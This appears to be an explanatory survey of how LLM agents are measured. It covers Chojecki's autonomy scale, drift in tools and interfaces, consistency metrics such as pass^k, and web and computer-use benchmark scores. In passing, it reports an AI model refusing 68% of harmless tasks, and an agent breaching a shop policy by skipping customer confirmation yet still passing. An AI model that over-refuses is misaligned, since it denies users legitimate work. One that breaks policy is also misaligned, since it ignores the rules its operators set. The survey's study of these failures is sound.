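# The uneven capability profile of current LLM agents: web use, breadth, planning, changing tools, retrieval and self-revision

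## The claimed profile and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. In an LLM agent, the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result, repeating this cycle until the model stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists coding, research, computer-use and conversational agents among the types that companies now run at scale.

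People often describe these agents as uneven, usually meaning that they are strong at web tasks and across many subjects but weak when their plans or tools change, when they must find information without a purpose-built search procedure, and when they must revise their own work. The clearest published source for this picture is a single sentence in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, November 2025), a theoretical paper. That sentence makes a somewhat different claim and is presented without data.

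### Agent, harness, profile

The software developer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent more briefly, as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop matters more than the tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call, with one answer and no outside action, as the limiting case of an agent, where only the model remains.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 12 March.

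1. The user states the goal, giving a day and a month but no year. The model receives the request together with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model asks for a flight search. The surrounding software runs the search and returns a list of flights.
3. The model picks a flight and calls the booking tool, filling in the date as 12 March 2024.
4. The tool rejects the call, because that date lies in the past.
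5. The model reads the error message, corrects the year and calls the tool again.

The error in step 4 is a real example from the Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when users left out the year. The tool's formal description could require a correctly written date, but not a future one. When the software didn't show the model the error message, the model sent the same bad call three times and the task failed. The model was capable of step 5 but lacked the information it needed.

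When judging an agent's results, Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Mistakes also compound over many steps, which cannot happen when a test consists of separate questions.

The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, manages what the model sees (its context) and carries out its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it, a distinction that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes from the product's own documentation. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, found no settled definition of the word and proposed eight components. For an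 agent that does research in a browser, these are:

- the search plan and the rule for stopping
- the pages and notes that the model gets to see
- the tools themselves
- standing instructions, such as a preference for primary sources
- limits on which sites the agent can reach
- the list of actions that need a person's approval
- checks that the cited pages support the conclusions
- the machinery for retries and time limits

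The choice of harness can change a score substantially. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one task (2%) with one harness and six (12%) with another. The exact ratio means little because the counts are so small and the comparison did not control for computing power. Still, a score reflects both the model and the harness, and a weakness may come from either.

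Chojecki's claim depends on what counts as orchestration, the part of the harness that exerts control from outside the model's own choices, such as a fixed search procedure, assigned roles, subagents (helper agents that the main agent hands work to) or a separate checker. Every harness contains a little orchestration, even if only a stopping rule, so "without orchestration" is always a matter of degree.

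A capability profile is an agent's set of separate scores on several abilities, rather than one overall score. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term for an agent's results across batteries, where a battery is a set of tasks with fixed rules for sampling, scoring and counting resources. The scores are kept separate because agents with the same average can suit different jobs. For example, an agent that scores 0.6 on everything has the same average as one that scores 0.9 on looking things up and 0.3 on recovering from a failed tool.

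### The sentence and its letters

Chojecki proposes a scale for autonomous AI, named after Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by energy use. The scale has ten axes, each running from 0 to 1, and an index that combines them. In the paper's fifth section, Chojecki writes that the leading LLM agents usually get high scores on W and G, "mixed" ones on P and T "under drift", and low ones on R, S and E unless someone adds explicit orchestration and revision loops.

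| Letter | Axis | What the score measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | World-model fidelity | Whether the agent attaches accurate, well-calibrated probabilities to statements that someone can check | High |
| G | Generality | The share of task families in which the agent's average quality reaches a set threshold | High |
| P | Planning depth | How long a chain of dependent steps the agent completes, relative to a target length | Mixed |
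| T | Tool economy | How many of the required kinds of tool the agent uses, and how often it succeeds while their interfaces change | Mixed |
| R | Self-revision | The gain from changes the agent makes to its own model, policy or workflow, compared with a frozen copy | Low |
| S | Sociality | The gain from letting several agents or roles work on a task instead of one, on the same budget | Low |
| E | Embodiment | Reliability and safety in the physical world, for robots only | Low |

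Autonomy, memory and economic throughput make up the other three axes, and the sentence gives them no rating.

W concerns calibration, not the web, and R does not mean retrieval. When a well-calibrated agent puts a 70% probability on each of many statements, about 70% of them turn out true. An agent could be badly calibrated and still fill in web forms correctly. Chojecki's definitions include browsers among the tools T covers, so work on changing websites would fall under T, which he rates as mixed. Retrieval, or finding a needed item in a large store, makes up half of the memory score, and the sentence leaves memory out. A table elsewhere in the paper also suggests calibrated retrieval as a probe for W, which would put part of retrieval under an axis rated high. The sentence therefore doesn't show that agents are strong on the web or weak at retrieval.

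When people repeat the claim, they also tend to turn "mixed" into "weak" and change what "planning" means. P rewards depth, that is, the completion of long chains in which each step depends on the one before. It does not separately measure what an agent does after a step fails. The common version of the claim, that agents do badly when plans change, is about recovery, and an agent might be good at long plans and poor at recovery, or the reverse.

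The low ratings, by contrast, follow largely from how the axes are defined. S measures what several roles add to one, so a system without orchestration, which has only one role, has no gain to measure. R requires an event in which the agent changes itself. An agent that notices and fixes a slip in its answer gets no credit on R, although most people would call that revising its own work. Chojecki's definition of the "Agentic LLM" level also sets R at zero, so low self-revision at that level is part of the definition rather than a finding. Software agents have no body, and the paper's default weights for them leave out E.

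Chojecki tested no real agent and cites nothing for the sentence. The section that contains it opens with the disclaimer "No claims about actual systems are made here," but a passage labeled "Context" a few paragraphs later contains a claim about actual systems. In the same passage, Chojecki recommends OWA-Bench over i.i.d. question answering, which tests systems on separate questions drawn independently from one fixed distribution, where no answer affects the next question. The paper outlines OWA-Bench but leaves it for later work.

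The paper does contain one table of scores, and its caption describes the numbers as synthetic. They are averages over 100 simulated runs of four imaginary systems, and they fit the sentence poorly. The "Agentic LLM" row gives G, supposedly high, a score of 0.33. P stands above it at 0.47 and T at 0.59, and those two are supposed to be mixed. W comes to 0.58, a hair below T and just short of the 0.60 that the paper's default thresholds require for its second level. The low end agrees better, with R at 0.00 and S at 0.18, while E has no column. In the row for an "Orchestrator", which adds a planner, workers and a critic, R rises to 0.38 and S to 0.46, as the sentence would lead one to expect. But Chojecki supplied both the sentence and the numbers, so their agreement is no more evidence than their disagreement. (Scores on different axes also depend on reference points that the paper leaves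 open, which makes any ranking among them loose.)

Two weeks later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) made the profile the main result and the single combined score optional. That paper also generated and analysed no data. None of this makes the sentence false, but it reads like a follower's impression of the field in November 2025, and each part of it needs testing against existing agents.

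### Drift, toolset change and disruption

"Under drift" is the vaguest phrase in the claim. Chojecki mostly uses it for changes to page layouts, labels and data formats, but in his plans for OWA-Bench he also applies it to withdrawn software and altered requirements. These changes place different demands on an agent, and the example of a train journey helps to distinguish them.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to check morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai for next Wednesday and add them to a travel list. The agent has tools to get today's date, look up station codes, find tickets and write to the list. The altered version adds a note on where to look up the station code to the description of the ticket tool's departure field, but doesn't change how the tool works.

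Interface drift is a change in how a tool or web page is named, described or laid out while its function stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) studies two clear cases, in which a tool's parameters are renamed or the examples that accompany it still use old names. The paper also counts the addition of tools with similar descriptions as drift, but this changes which tools are available, so it fits better under the next heading.

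A toolset change is the addition or removal of a tool, or an alteration in what a tool does. If the railway's developers replaced the ticket search with a different tool, the agent would have to find the new tool and work out what it does, rather than just recognize an old one under a new name. The Model Context Protocol standard allows the list of available tools to change over time, and such changes are common. Liu and colleagues examined the version histories of 515 tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found that developers had dropped 22.1% of the original tools by the latest version. Toolset changes are not always clearly distinct from drift. For example, the altered ticket tool also gains a minimum-price filter, which Liu and colleagues class as a parameter edit that preserves the tool's core function. An agent that ignores the filter can finish the old task as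 before.

Disruption occurs when a tool or a step fails during the task and the agent must find another route. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests this by letting a tool work in the early steps and then simulating its failure. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes both failures that produce an error message and failures that do not, in which case the agent must first notice that something is wrong. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models a plan as a network of actions in which some rely on the effects of others, so when one action fails, the results of every action that depends on it may be wrong. If the ticket search fails, for example, the entry in the travel list may be wrong, but the station codes are still good. The agent can then repair the broken part, make a new plan from its current state, or give up.

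If a tool server disappears before the agent starts, the toolset has changed, but if it disappears halfway through a task such as a booking, that is a disruption. Liu and colleagues checked remotely hosted tool servers weekly for three months and saw the share that still worked fall from 72.7% to 52.0%.

Some changes do not affect an agent's tools. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery directory that moves to a new location while the delivery policy stays the same. An agent that has kept notes from earlier tasks should correct the path and keep the policy. It may instead find the directory and finish the job but leave the old path in its notes, or it may rewrite the whole entry and lose the policy. All three outcomes can earn the same score on the current task. The difference shows up later, and it concerns self-revision more than tool use.

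Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025) measured it under competing goals in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The term shares a word with those above but has little else in common with them, because it concerns what an agent pursues, while the claimed profile concerns what an agent can do.

### Six questions

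Taken together, the common description and Chojecki's sentence raise six questions that evidence can answer.

1. Web use: how reliably do agents complete tasks on websites? The common description rates them strong, and Chojecki gives no separate rating.
2. Breadth: on what share of different task families does an agent reach a set standard? Both versions put this high.
3. Planning: how long a chain of dependent steps can an agent complete, and does it find another route when a step fails? Chojecki's "mixed" applies to the first half only.
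4. Changing tools: how much does an agent lose under interface drift, and how much under a toolset change?
5. Retrieval: can an agent find what it needs in the web, a document collection, a tool catalogue or its own records when no one has built the search procedure for it?
6. Self-revision: does an agent get better results by correcting its own output, or by making lasting changes to its tools, notes, workflow or weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets)?

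## The theory of tests that separate uneven agents

An average score can hide an agent's capability profile. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested eight models on three kinds of question about how agents should behave. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.95 on choosing an agent's next move (whether to act, ask, stop and so on), 0.95 on diagnosing what went wrong in a transcript, and 0.28 on going ahead with harmless tasks when material from its tools might be hostile. It refused 68% of those harmless tasks. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.74, 0.69 and 0.71. Haiku's average is slightly higher, at 0.725 compared with 0.714, so anyone choosing by the average would pick Haiku.

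Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the questions and the answer key, and the eight models chose labels instead of carrying out tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about real agents. But when any test averages its scores, a high score in one area can offset a low score in another.

### Independent questions, dependent steps

Tests made of separate questions also don't measure how errors carry forward. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, so it scores 95% on separate questions. In a 20-step task where each step requires the previous one to be right and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it finishes only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A second agent makes just as many mistakes but notices and fixes half of them, which raises its effective success rate to 97.5% per step. It finishes the same task 60% of the time. A test that marks first answers to separate questions would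 give both agents the same score.

Such a test also presents every question in the same format, so its score doesn't measure how well an agent handles tools whose names change every few weeks.

Chojecki offers his battery as the alternative to i.i.d. question answering, but it also draws its samples independently from one fixed distribution. It differs in that each draw picks a task, a random seed and a drift together, then starts a run in which every step depends on earlier ones. The statistics stay simple because the runs are independent of each other.

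### How the battery works

The battery has eight parts, which Chojecki writes as (T, F, S, Q\*, μ, D, Π, R). In a small battery for travel agents they might be:

- T, the tasks, such as booking a hotel room or claiming a refund for a late train
- F, the grouping of tasks into families, such as bookings and refunds
- S, a scoring rule for each task, which turns the record of a run into a quality score from 0 to 1
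- Q\*, the quality that counts as success on each task
- μ, the rule for drawing a task, a seed and a drift
- D, the drifts that a tester can apply, such as a renamed button
- Π, the seeds, numbers that fix the random details so that others can repeat a run
- R, the price list for resources, including fees, computing time and minutes of human help

One draw might combine the refund task, seed 41 and a drift that renames "Submit" and inserts an extra page. The agent then works within its budget. The tester takes from the record the quality score, whether that score reached the required level, the number of actions the agent took without human interruption, the depth of the plan and the cost. After many draws, the tester computes a score for each axis and estimates its uncertainty by resampling the runs.

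Chojecki also sets conditions for a valid battery. Each family needs at least five tasks, every intended size of drift must have some chance of occurring, prices must stay fixed while a leaderboard is open, and outsiders must be able to repeat the runs. These rules prevent a developer from reporting results from the mildest drifts alone. More oddly, he also requires a "proper" scoring rule, a forecasting term for a rule that gives people the best expected score when they state their honest probability. This suits W, the calibration axis, but he does not explain how it applies to a refund claim, which either goes through or does not.

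A drift operator takes a task's environment and returns an altered one. It can make a specific change, such as reordering the elements of a page, or a change whose size comes from a bell curve. The tool score T combines success under these drifts with two measures of range:

T = (coverage × success under drift × size)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the required kinds of tool that the agent used. Size grows with the number of kinds required, but more slowly as that number rises. Suppose a task set requires five kinds of tool, and the agent uses four of them, for a coverage of 0.8, and succeeds in 60% of runs under drift. If the size scale reaches its maximum at 20 kinds, five kinds give a size of 0.59. The combined score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.59, or about 0.66.

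This formula doesn't include a score from before the drift, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time with or without changes gets the same T as one that falls from 95% to 60%, although only the second has trouble with drift. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy after a change by accuracy before it and caps the result at 1, which gives the first agent 1.0 and the second 0.63. This ratio doesn't show how often an agent succeeds, since one that succeeds 10% of the time before and after a change also gets 1.0, so a tester needs both the ratio and the success rate. Chojecki uses a baseline in a separate test, called maintenance closure. To qualify as "self-improving", a system must keep at least 80% of its starting index for seven days of changes with no human patches.

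Planning depth has a different problem, because Chojecki defines it both as the longest chain of prerequisite actions that the agent carried out and as the smallest depth at which it solves the task. Suppose a train booking needs four dependent steps, and an agent takes a roundabout route of seven, each feeding the next. With a target depth of ten, it scores 0.7 under the first definition, which rewards the detour, and 0.4 under the second. Chojecki's follow-up a week later, *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025), counts only successful runs. Long failures then earn no credit, but a roundabout success still scores higher than a direct one if testers use the longest chain.

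### Six suites without tasks

OWA-Bench, short for Open-World Agency Benchmark, would apply this design in six suites. Chojecki describes each in words.

| Suite | What the agent has to do | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| ToolQuest | Find an online service that programs can call, log in, work out its data format and produce a report or dataset | Access keys, the names of addresses and fields, the way results split into pages |
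| ChangeSurf | Complete a fixed goal on a website, such as a reservation, over repeated attempts | Page structure, labels, extra screens, limits on the rate of requests |
| ProjForge | Build and maintain a small software product for 30 days | Versions of outside code, withdrawn features, usage quotas, the machines that run the tests |
| MultiCrew | Divide a job among agents with different roles and combine their work | Acceptance criteria, late constraints, which roles are available |
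| RoboSim2Real (optional) | Learn a physical skill in simulation and perform it on a real robot | Sensor noise, friction, load, the robot's built-in software |
| SelfRev | Propose changes to its own workflow, tools or model, test them, and keep those that help | Mostly what the agent itself changes |

The agents would not know when a change was coming. ChangeSurf is the closest of the six to a test of interface drift, although adding a screen also changes the procedure. ToolQuest combines renamed fields with disruption (services that sometimes fail). ProjForge adds withdrawn features, which are toolset changes. Testers could not tell what caused a low score on either unless they varied one kind of change at a time. Chojecki asks for results at several sizes of drift, but not for separate results for each kind of change.

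SelfRev has the most careful comparison. The tester measures the agent before and after it revises itself, does the same with a frozen copy, and subtracts the copy's gain. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new search index and rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 for unrelated reasons, so the gain attributed to the revision is 0.04. If reversing the revision doesn't remove that gain, something else caused it.

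None of the six suites has retrieval as its main subject. Chojecki puts it in an additional set of short tests, where an agent must pass two thresholds to reach the higher levels of his scale. At least 85% of the items it retrieves must check out, and its hallucination rate, which he defines as the share of retrieved items that do not check out, must not exceed 5%. The first threshold is therefore redundant, because any agent that meets the second has at least 95% of its items check out. A trial run with real agents would probably have revealed this mistake.

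No one has run such a trial. Chojecki's follow-ups of 24 November and 3 December 2025 contain no tasks either, and a year later no public release appears to exist. It is therefore unknown whether the suites can separate uneven agents, and the only support for the proposal is mathematical.

### Putting a profile into one number

To combine the axes, Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean. Instead of adding the scores, the tester raises each to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and takes a root:

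index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ)^(1/W)

Here each x is an axis score, each w its weight, and W the sum of the weights. Low scores pull a product down more than they pull down a sum. An optional penalty goes further. The tester divides the lowest score by the median score, takes the square root under the default setting, and multiplies the index by the result. With equal weights, three profiles come out like this:

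| Scores on five axes | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The method works in the first two rows, where the even and uneven agents have the same ordinary average but differ in the other two columns. The third row shows that an agent could raise its adjusted index by getting worse. That agent is identical to the second except for a lower middle score, yet its adjusted index is higher. The lower middle score brings the median down to the level of the lowest score, so their ratio becomes 1 and the penalty disappears.

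In *Psychometric Tests*, Chojecki offers a different penalty, subtracting a multiple of the variance, a standard measure of spread, from the average. With a multiple of 1 and costs left out, the second profile scores 0.39 and the third 0.36, which is the right order. But he does not fix the multiple, and if it is large enough, an agent's score falls when it improves at what it already does best.

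A single zero score makes the whole product zero. Chojecki lists this as a property of the index because he wants to penalise lopsided systems. But in the synthetic table of his first paper, the "Agentic LLM" has a self-revision score of 0.00 and an index of 0.40. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since even a score of 0.005 would give an index of about 0.2 under the default weights. The ordinary average of that row is 0.399, which rounds to the reported index. The "Self-Improving" row also matches its ordinary average, but the "Orchestrator" has an index of 0.59, above both its average of 0.57 and the roughly 0.55 that the formula gives, so no single formula seems to have produced the whole column.

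*Psychometric Tests* assumes a floor, a small positive value that replaces any score below it, and attributes it to the first paper. But the first paper's formula allows scores of exactly zero. Self-revision (R) has the largest default weight, 1.5, and is zero by definition at the "Agentic LLM" level. Without a floor, every agent at that level would therefore get an index of zero, however well it did on everything else, and the index could not distinguish between them. A floor would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the floor's value. With equal weights, the "Agentic LLM" row gives 0.28 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.21 with a floor of 0.001.

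The designer also influences scores by choosing the anchors, the two raw results that count as 0 and 1 on an axis. If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs, it scores 0.5 with anchors of 50% and 90%, but 0.8 with anchors of 30% and 80%. The same performance could therefore count as "mixed" or "high". Chojecki suggests a tuned single-agent LLM as the lower anchor, which would put an ordinary good agent near zero on every axis, but elsewhere in the same paper he suggests anchors based on educated adults. He also asks designers to publish their anchors, keep them fixed and show the raw scores, which would at least let readers redo the calculation.

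In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki makes a single overall score optional and takes the agent's worst result over all the batteries in each family of abilities. A strength therefore can't offset a weakness, either between families or within one. Nobody can run every possible battery, so a measured worst case is only the worst found so far, and a harder battery could later lower it.

He answers that a limited panel of tests can stand in for the rest if the panel is varied enough. He compares it to training for a mathematics olympiad on past papers, where students who have solved enough old problems are ready for new ones. The underlying theorem assumes that similar batteries produce similar scores. If every battery is within 0.05 of one on the panel, and scores change by at most twice the distance between batteries, then an agent that scores at least 0.9 on every battery in the panel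 will score at least 0.8 on all the others.

For agents, that assumption is in dispute. Renaming a parameter looks like a tiny change, but if it makes an agent fail, similar tests do not produce similar scores. Chojecki partly avoids this objection by calculating the distance between batteries from the statistical pattern of scores, along with the thresholds and the mix of resources, so a rename that made agents fail could count as a large distance. But then testers would have to run both batteries to measure that distance, and the theorem was meant to let them run fewer.

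### Success on every attempt

An agent can also be uneven from one attempt to the next at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in customer service. The agent has a set of database tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The policy does not allow both the return and the exchange, and she prefers whichever saves her more money. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result and checks that the agent told the customer the amounts she asked for. An agent that breaks the policy by processing the return without asking for confirmation can still pass.

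The customer's wording varies from run to run while the facts stay the same. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task several times and introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, the estimate is 15/28, or about 0.54.

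The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on every attempt, pass@8 is above 0.999 and pass^8 is 0.17.

Real results rarely fall so steeply, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest also has an average of 0.8, but its pass^8 is 0.8. In June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. So it solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never, which is an uneven profile within a single subject.

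More recent rankings depend on k, the number of attempts that must all succeed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that on the τ-bench leaderboard of 11 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led on single attempts with 0.70, but Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 led on pass^4 with 0.56. Qwen3.5 was third on single attempts, but its score fell by 12 points from single attempts to pass^4, while the others fell by about 18. Opus 4.5 is now an older model, so this ranking is out of date.

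They also compare OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. On retail tasks, reasoning added 14 points to pass^1 and 23 to pass^4, and they conclude that it improves consistency more than it improves single-attempt success. The figures do not establish this, because pass^k depends on how often an agent succeeds as well as how consistent it is. If an agent's chance of success on every task rose from 0.70 to 0.84, pass^4 would rise from 0.24 to 0.50, a gain of 26 points, without any separate effect on consistency.

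*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, measures steadiness by dividing pass^3 by pass^1. This only partly removes the effect of an agent's single-attempt success rate. If attempts are independent and tasks are equally hard, an agent with a pass^1 of 0.8 gets a ratio of 0.64, while one with a pass^1 of 0.5 gets 0.25. The benchmark also uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

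Rabanser and colleagues separate the two more fully. For each task they take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with an 80% chance on every task gets 0.36, while the one that always solves the same 80% of tasks gets 1.0. This is one of 12 measures they applied to 15 models on two benchmarks. Others cover how consistent an agent's actions are, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They score robustness separately for broken tools, changed interfaces and reworded instructions, which separates disruption from interface drift, as ToolQuest would not.

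Their main result, from February 2026, is that reliability had barely improved over 24 months of new models while accuracy had clearly risen, and that this was true of all the leading companies' models. This is the broadest evidence here that average performance can rise while some aspect of it barely improves. But their overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another. They leave safety out of the average because good behaviour in 99 runs would hide a catastrophe in the hundredth, and they advise readers to look at the separate measures.

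Repeating a task alone does not test an agent under changed conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticizes τ-bench for this, since τ-bench's tools work the same way in every run, and adds altered conditions and deliberate faults to the repeated attempts.

### What existing tests leave out

Mazaheri and Mazaheri graded 15 existing benchmarks on how directly they test six kinds of agent behaviour. A benchmark got 2 if it scored the behaviour directly, 1 if its tasks only called for it, and 0 otherwise. Nine benchmarks directly scored tool use, four scored security, three scored diagnosing where a run went wrong, two scored control decisions and one scored memory. None directly scored efficiency, meaning the steps, time and money an agent uses.

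The last figure depends on which 15 benchmarks they counted. The list in their main text differs from the table of grades in three places, and the totals come from the table. OSWorld-Human is on the list but missing from the table. It measures efficiency directly by comparing an agent's steps with the shortest route a person would take. The best agent of mid-2025 scored 42.5% on it by the usual measure and 17.4% by a stricter one that penalized unnecessary steps. If they had graded it, efficiency would presumably have had one strong benchmark.

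The choice of the six behaviours matters more for the claimed profile. They do not include interface drift, retrieval or self-revision, so the audit cannot show how well benchmarks cover these three of the six questions about that profile. Recovery from a failed step appears only as one of six control decisions, alongside acting, asking, refusing, stopping and confirming. The two benchmarks with top grades for control are τ-bench and ToolSandbox, a test in which the agent's actions change what it can do later. Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that ToolSandbox is not mainly a test of stopping, recovering or refusing. A top grade for control therefore does not mean that a benchmark measures recovery separately.

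Newer work has begun to measure efficiency. *Beyond Task Success* (November 2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a set of 191 long tasks. For each task, people mapped the evidence an agent could legitimately need, and a program credits each tool call that obtains some of this evidence or helps a later call obtain it. The benchmark can therefore distinguish an agent that reaches the right answer directly from one that gets there after dozens of pointless searches. All the models use the same harness and tools, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the models but also means that the benchmark, as published, cannot show what happens when the tools change.

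## Scores on web and computer-use benchmarks

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The best models of 2026 beat the human baseline on a leading computer-use test, but that test runs on a prepared desktop computer. The most detailed recent study of agents on live websites used small models from 2025, which failed at most of their tasks.

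### How an agent reads and uses a page

An agent can read a web page as code. The document object model (DOM), the browser's internal version of the page, lists every element with its attributes and its place in the structure. The DOM can be very long, so many harnesses give the model a shorter version, the accessibility tree, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind people. It lists the text, links, buttons and boxes, each with a label. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) show their agents a sample based on Google's home page, in which item 163 is the search box and item 40 is the "About" link. To search, an agent sends the harness a command to type into item 163.

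Other agents take a screenshot as input and output a position to click. The tidiness of the page's code no longer matters, but the model has to find the right spot. The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark measures only this skill. OpenAI's release page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 92.7%, up from 76.9% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness also determines how the model expresses an action, which can greatly affect how many of its actions are valid. Aghzal and colleagues tried three formats with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid. When it picked from a numbered list of every action possible on the page, 2% were invalid. A third format, which added Google searches and direct jumps to a web address, produced 3%. The model was still sometimes unsure what to do. With the numbered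 list it then tended to choose arbitrarily, and with the third format it often ran a search and ended up on another site.

Testers then have to work out whether the agent succeeded. If they run the website themselves, a program can check its database, as in τ-bench. On live sites they can't see the database, so they rely on human reviewers, rules about which pages the agent reached, or a second language model that reads the record of the run and the final page.

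Most benchmarks score a task as all or nothing. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to list five reviews and finds four. It gets the same zero as an agent that never opens the right page.

### WebArena

WebArena (Zhou et al., 2023) tests agents on 812 tasks using working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Testers host the copies themselves and can reset them after each attempt, so every agent starts from the same pages. In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, and people completed about 78%.

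Some of WebArena's original checks required an exact string of text, so they could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. Some task instructions were also ambiguous. A later version, WebArena Verified, keeps the websites but repairs the faulty checks and unclear tasks, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Academic groups still use WebArena. In March 2026, Shahnovsky and Dror reported a success rate of 38.41% for an agent that looks at the current page, takes one action and looks again. That is well below the human success rate, but it is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do, because research groups often test cheaper ones. OpenAI's list of computer-use scores for GPT-6 Astra does not include WebArena.

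*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) measured how success varies across 381 WebArena tasks. Five models, the newest from 2025, attempted each task five times. Across the 25 attempts per task, the models solved 14 tasks every time, 209 some of the time and 158 never. Some of the 158 may not be hard, since a faulty check would also reject every attempt.

### OSWorld and the human baseline

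OSWorld tests an agent on a whole computer instead of only a browser. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, the current version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks involving files, spreadsheets, creative software and settings on a machine running Ubuntu. When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks, against a human baseline of 72.4%. In July 2025 its maintainers fixed more than 300 problems in the tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified.

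By June 2026 the leading models had passed the human baseline. R&D World (2026), which collected scores from the companies' own documents, lists 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The blog CodingFleet lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%. The human baseline predates the repairs, though, so people might also do better on the corrected tasks. Since many of the tasks don't involve a browser, an agent could score well on this benchmark and still be mediocre at using websites.

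Companies have since moved to a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, which gives agents credit for the parts of a task they complete. The companies don't all run it the same way. Anthropic changed some tasks and part of the grading for its figures, which the website Tabbit reproduces. OpenAI used the official settings, but only the tasks that work without an internet connection. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

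| Model | Anthropic's version | Official settings, offline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% |

Opus 5 is the only model with a score in both columns, and its two scores differ by 5.2 points. Fable 5.1 appears to lead GPT-6 Astra by 5.3 points, but nearly all of that gap could come from the difference between the two versions. On the same version, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points. The offline tasks can't involve live websites, so GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is not direct evidence of how well it uses the web.

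Partial credit makes the agents look more dependable than they are. Fable 5.1 earns more than three-quarters of the available credit, but it passes every checkpoint in only 41.7% of tasks on AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September. The stricter figure matters more to someone who wants a flight booked, because a booking that stops before payment is no use.

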